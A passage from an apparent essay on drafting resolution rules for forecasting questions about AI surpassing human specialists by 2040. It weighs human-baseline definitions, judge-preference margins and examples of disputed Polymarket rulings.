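> This question resolves yes if, by the end of 2040, an AI system greatly outperforms the best human specialists of 2026 in at least 90 percent of the listed fields. The system must do so without help from people or living brain cells. An emulated brain counts as an AI system. Living specialists may stand in for those of 2026. They may have had any drug, implant or medical treatment already in use that year, but no newer kind. During the test, they may use books and software, but not AI that writes text, code or proofs. "Greatly outperforms" means that expert judges, without knowing who produced which work, prefer the system's work at least 90 percent of the time. If these rules leave a case unclear, the judges should choose the ruling that best reflects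 how far AI has surpassed people as they were in 2026.

Under this clause, Dana is neither a candidate nor one of the people candidates are compared with, because her implant is a newer kind. The AI that surpasses everyone except Dana therefore qualifies. The mathematician may take modafinil, and a company can enter its AI as a candidate but not its staff.

The clause doesn't mention embryo selection because children selected for predicted IQ will still be at school in 2040. A question closing in 2070 could require the specialists to have been born before 2025, which a judge can check from birth certificates without genetic tests.

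The ban on AI makes the specialists somewhat weaker than real specialists of 2026, many of whom used AI every day. The writer could instead let them use the models of 2026, but someone would have to keep those models running for 14 years. The specialists also have newer knowledge than those of 2026, which makes the test harder for the AI. A clear win for the AI would therefore be convincing, but a narrow loss might only reflect 14 years of human progress.

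If the question's writer defines the margin by how often judges prefer the AI's work, no one has to measure intelligence on a scale with equal steps. The best chess programs would pass comfortably, because their lead over Carlsen corresponds to about 96 percent of the available points. But an AI that was only slightly better every time would pass too. The writer could address this by choosing problems that the best specialists usually fail to solve.

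Unlike the judges in the Turing test, these judges should be free to use AI and any other aid to check the work. They have to recognise which of two proofs is correct or which design works, and better judges would make the result more accurate without raising the human standard.

### The cost of more fine print

Each added condition gives people something else to overlook or argue about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* says traders now use "rulescuck" for someone who correctly predicts an event but loses the bet on a technicality. For example, Polymarket, a large prediction market, asked whether the United States would invade Venezuela. It defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the American government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket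 still ruled that no invasion had occurred, because the United States did not seem to be trying to control territory.

A question that names a precise source can still be decided wrongly. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to decide whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the ruling, a false Russian advance appeared on the map, and Polymarket ruled yes. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. A superintelligence question that depended on one laboratory's test results would give someone a similar reason to tamper with them.

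But vague rules cause disputes too. Traders on Polymarket bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. Most news organisations at first declined to call the jacket he wore a suit, but some later did. The voters who settle Polymarket's disputes changed sides several times before deciding on no. The media consensus that casens's question relies on could shift in the same way. According to Roll Call, President Trump has said he will call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the media adopted his term, a judge could find plenty of articles announcing superintelligence even if AI had not improved.

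Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance, but points out that disputes are rare. Polymarket resolves about a thousand markets a month, and its competitor Kalshi resolves close to five thousand. A superintelligence question is much more likely than a typical market to end in a dispute, because it may stay open for decades and depends on a word whose meaning people already disagree about.

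It is hard to tell how many forecasters read the rules. The gap between 85 percent on Metaculus and 52 percent on Manifold may mean that some people were forecasting AI's ability to imitate humans while others were forecasting the outcome under the bet's exact conditions. But the two sites also have different users and incentives, so the gap is only weak evidence that people skip the rules. Question writers can help by putting the main conditions in the title. A title such as "Will an AI far surpass the best unaided humans of 2026 by 2040?" takes a few seconds to read and prevents most of the confusion about enhanced humans.

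Astral Codex Ten discusses a proposal to have AI write the rules, since it can list pages of edge cases. An early AI model, Claude Instant, wrote the EU market's criteria, and they were still unclear. Current models would probably do much better. But forecasters would still have to read the rules, so it may be more useful to have an AI look for gaps in a short rule than write a long one.

Another option is to specify less in the question and leave more to the judges. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, which a panel agreed on by both sides will decide with "broad discretion". The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They are also supposed to consider whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so that AI doesn't fail a task merely because nobody has tried to make it do that task. This approach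 handles surprises well, but bettors have to forecast the judges' opinions as well as the progress of AI.

For a bet or a forecasting question, a short clause with a stated purpose is a reasonable compromise. The clause settles foreseeable cases, such as implants and AI tools, and the judges use the purpose to decide the rest. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules similarly allow changes that serve Turing's intent. Discretion is much less suitable for the Sanders–Casar bill, because a developer facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance which systems are illegal. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish a dated list of tests and human scores, and update the tests without changing the human standard.
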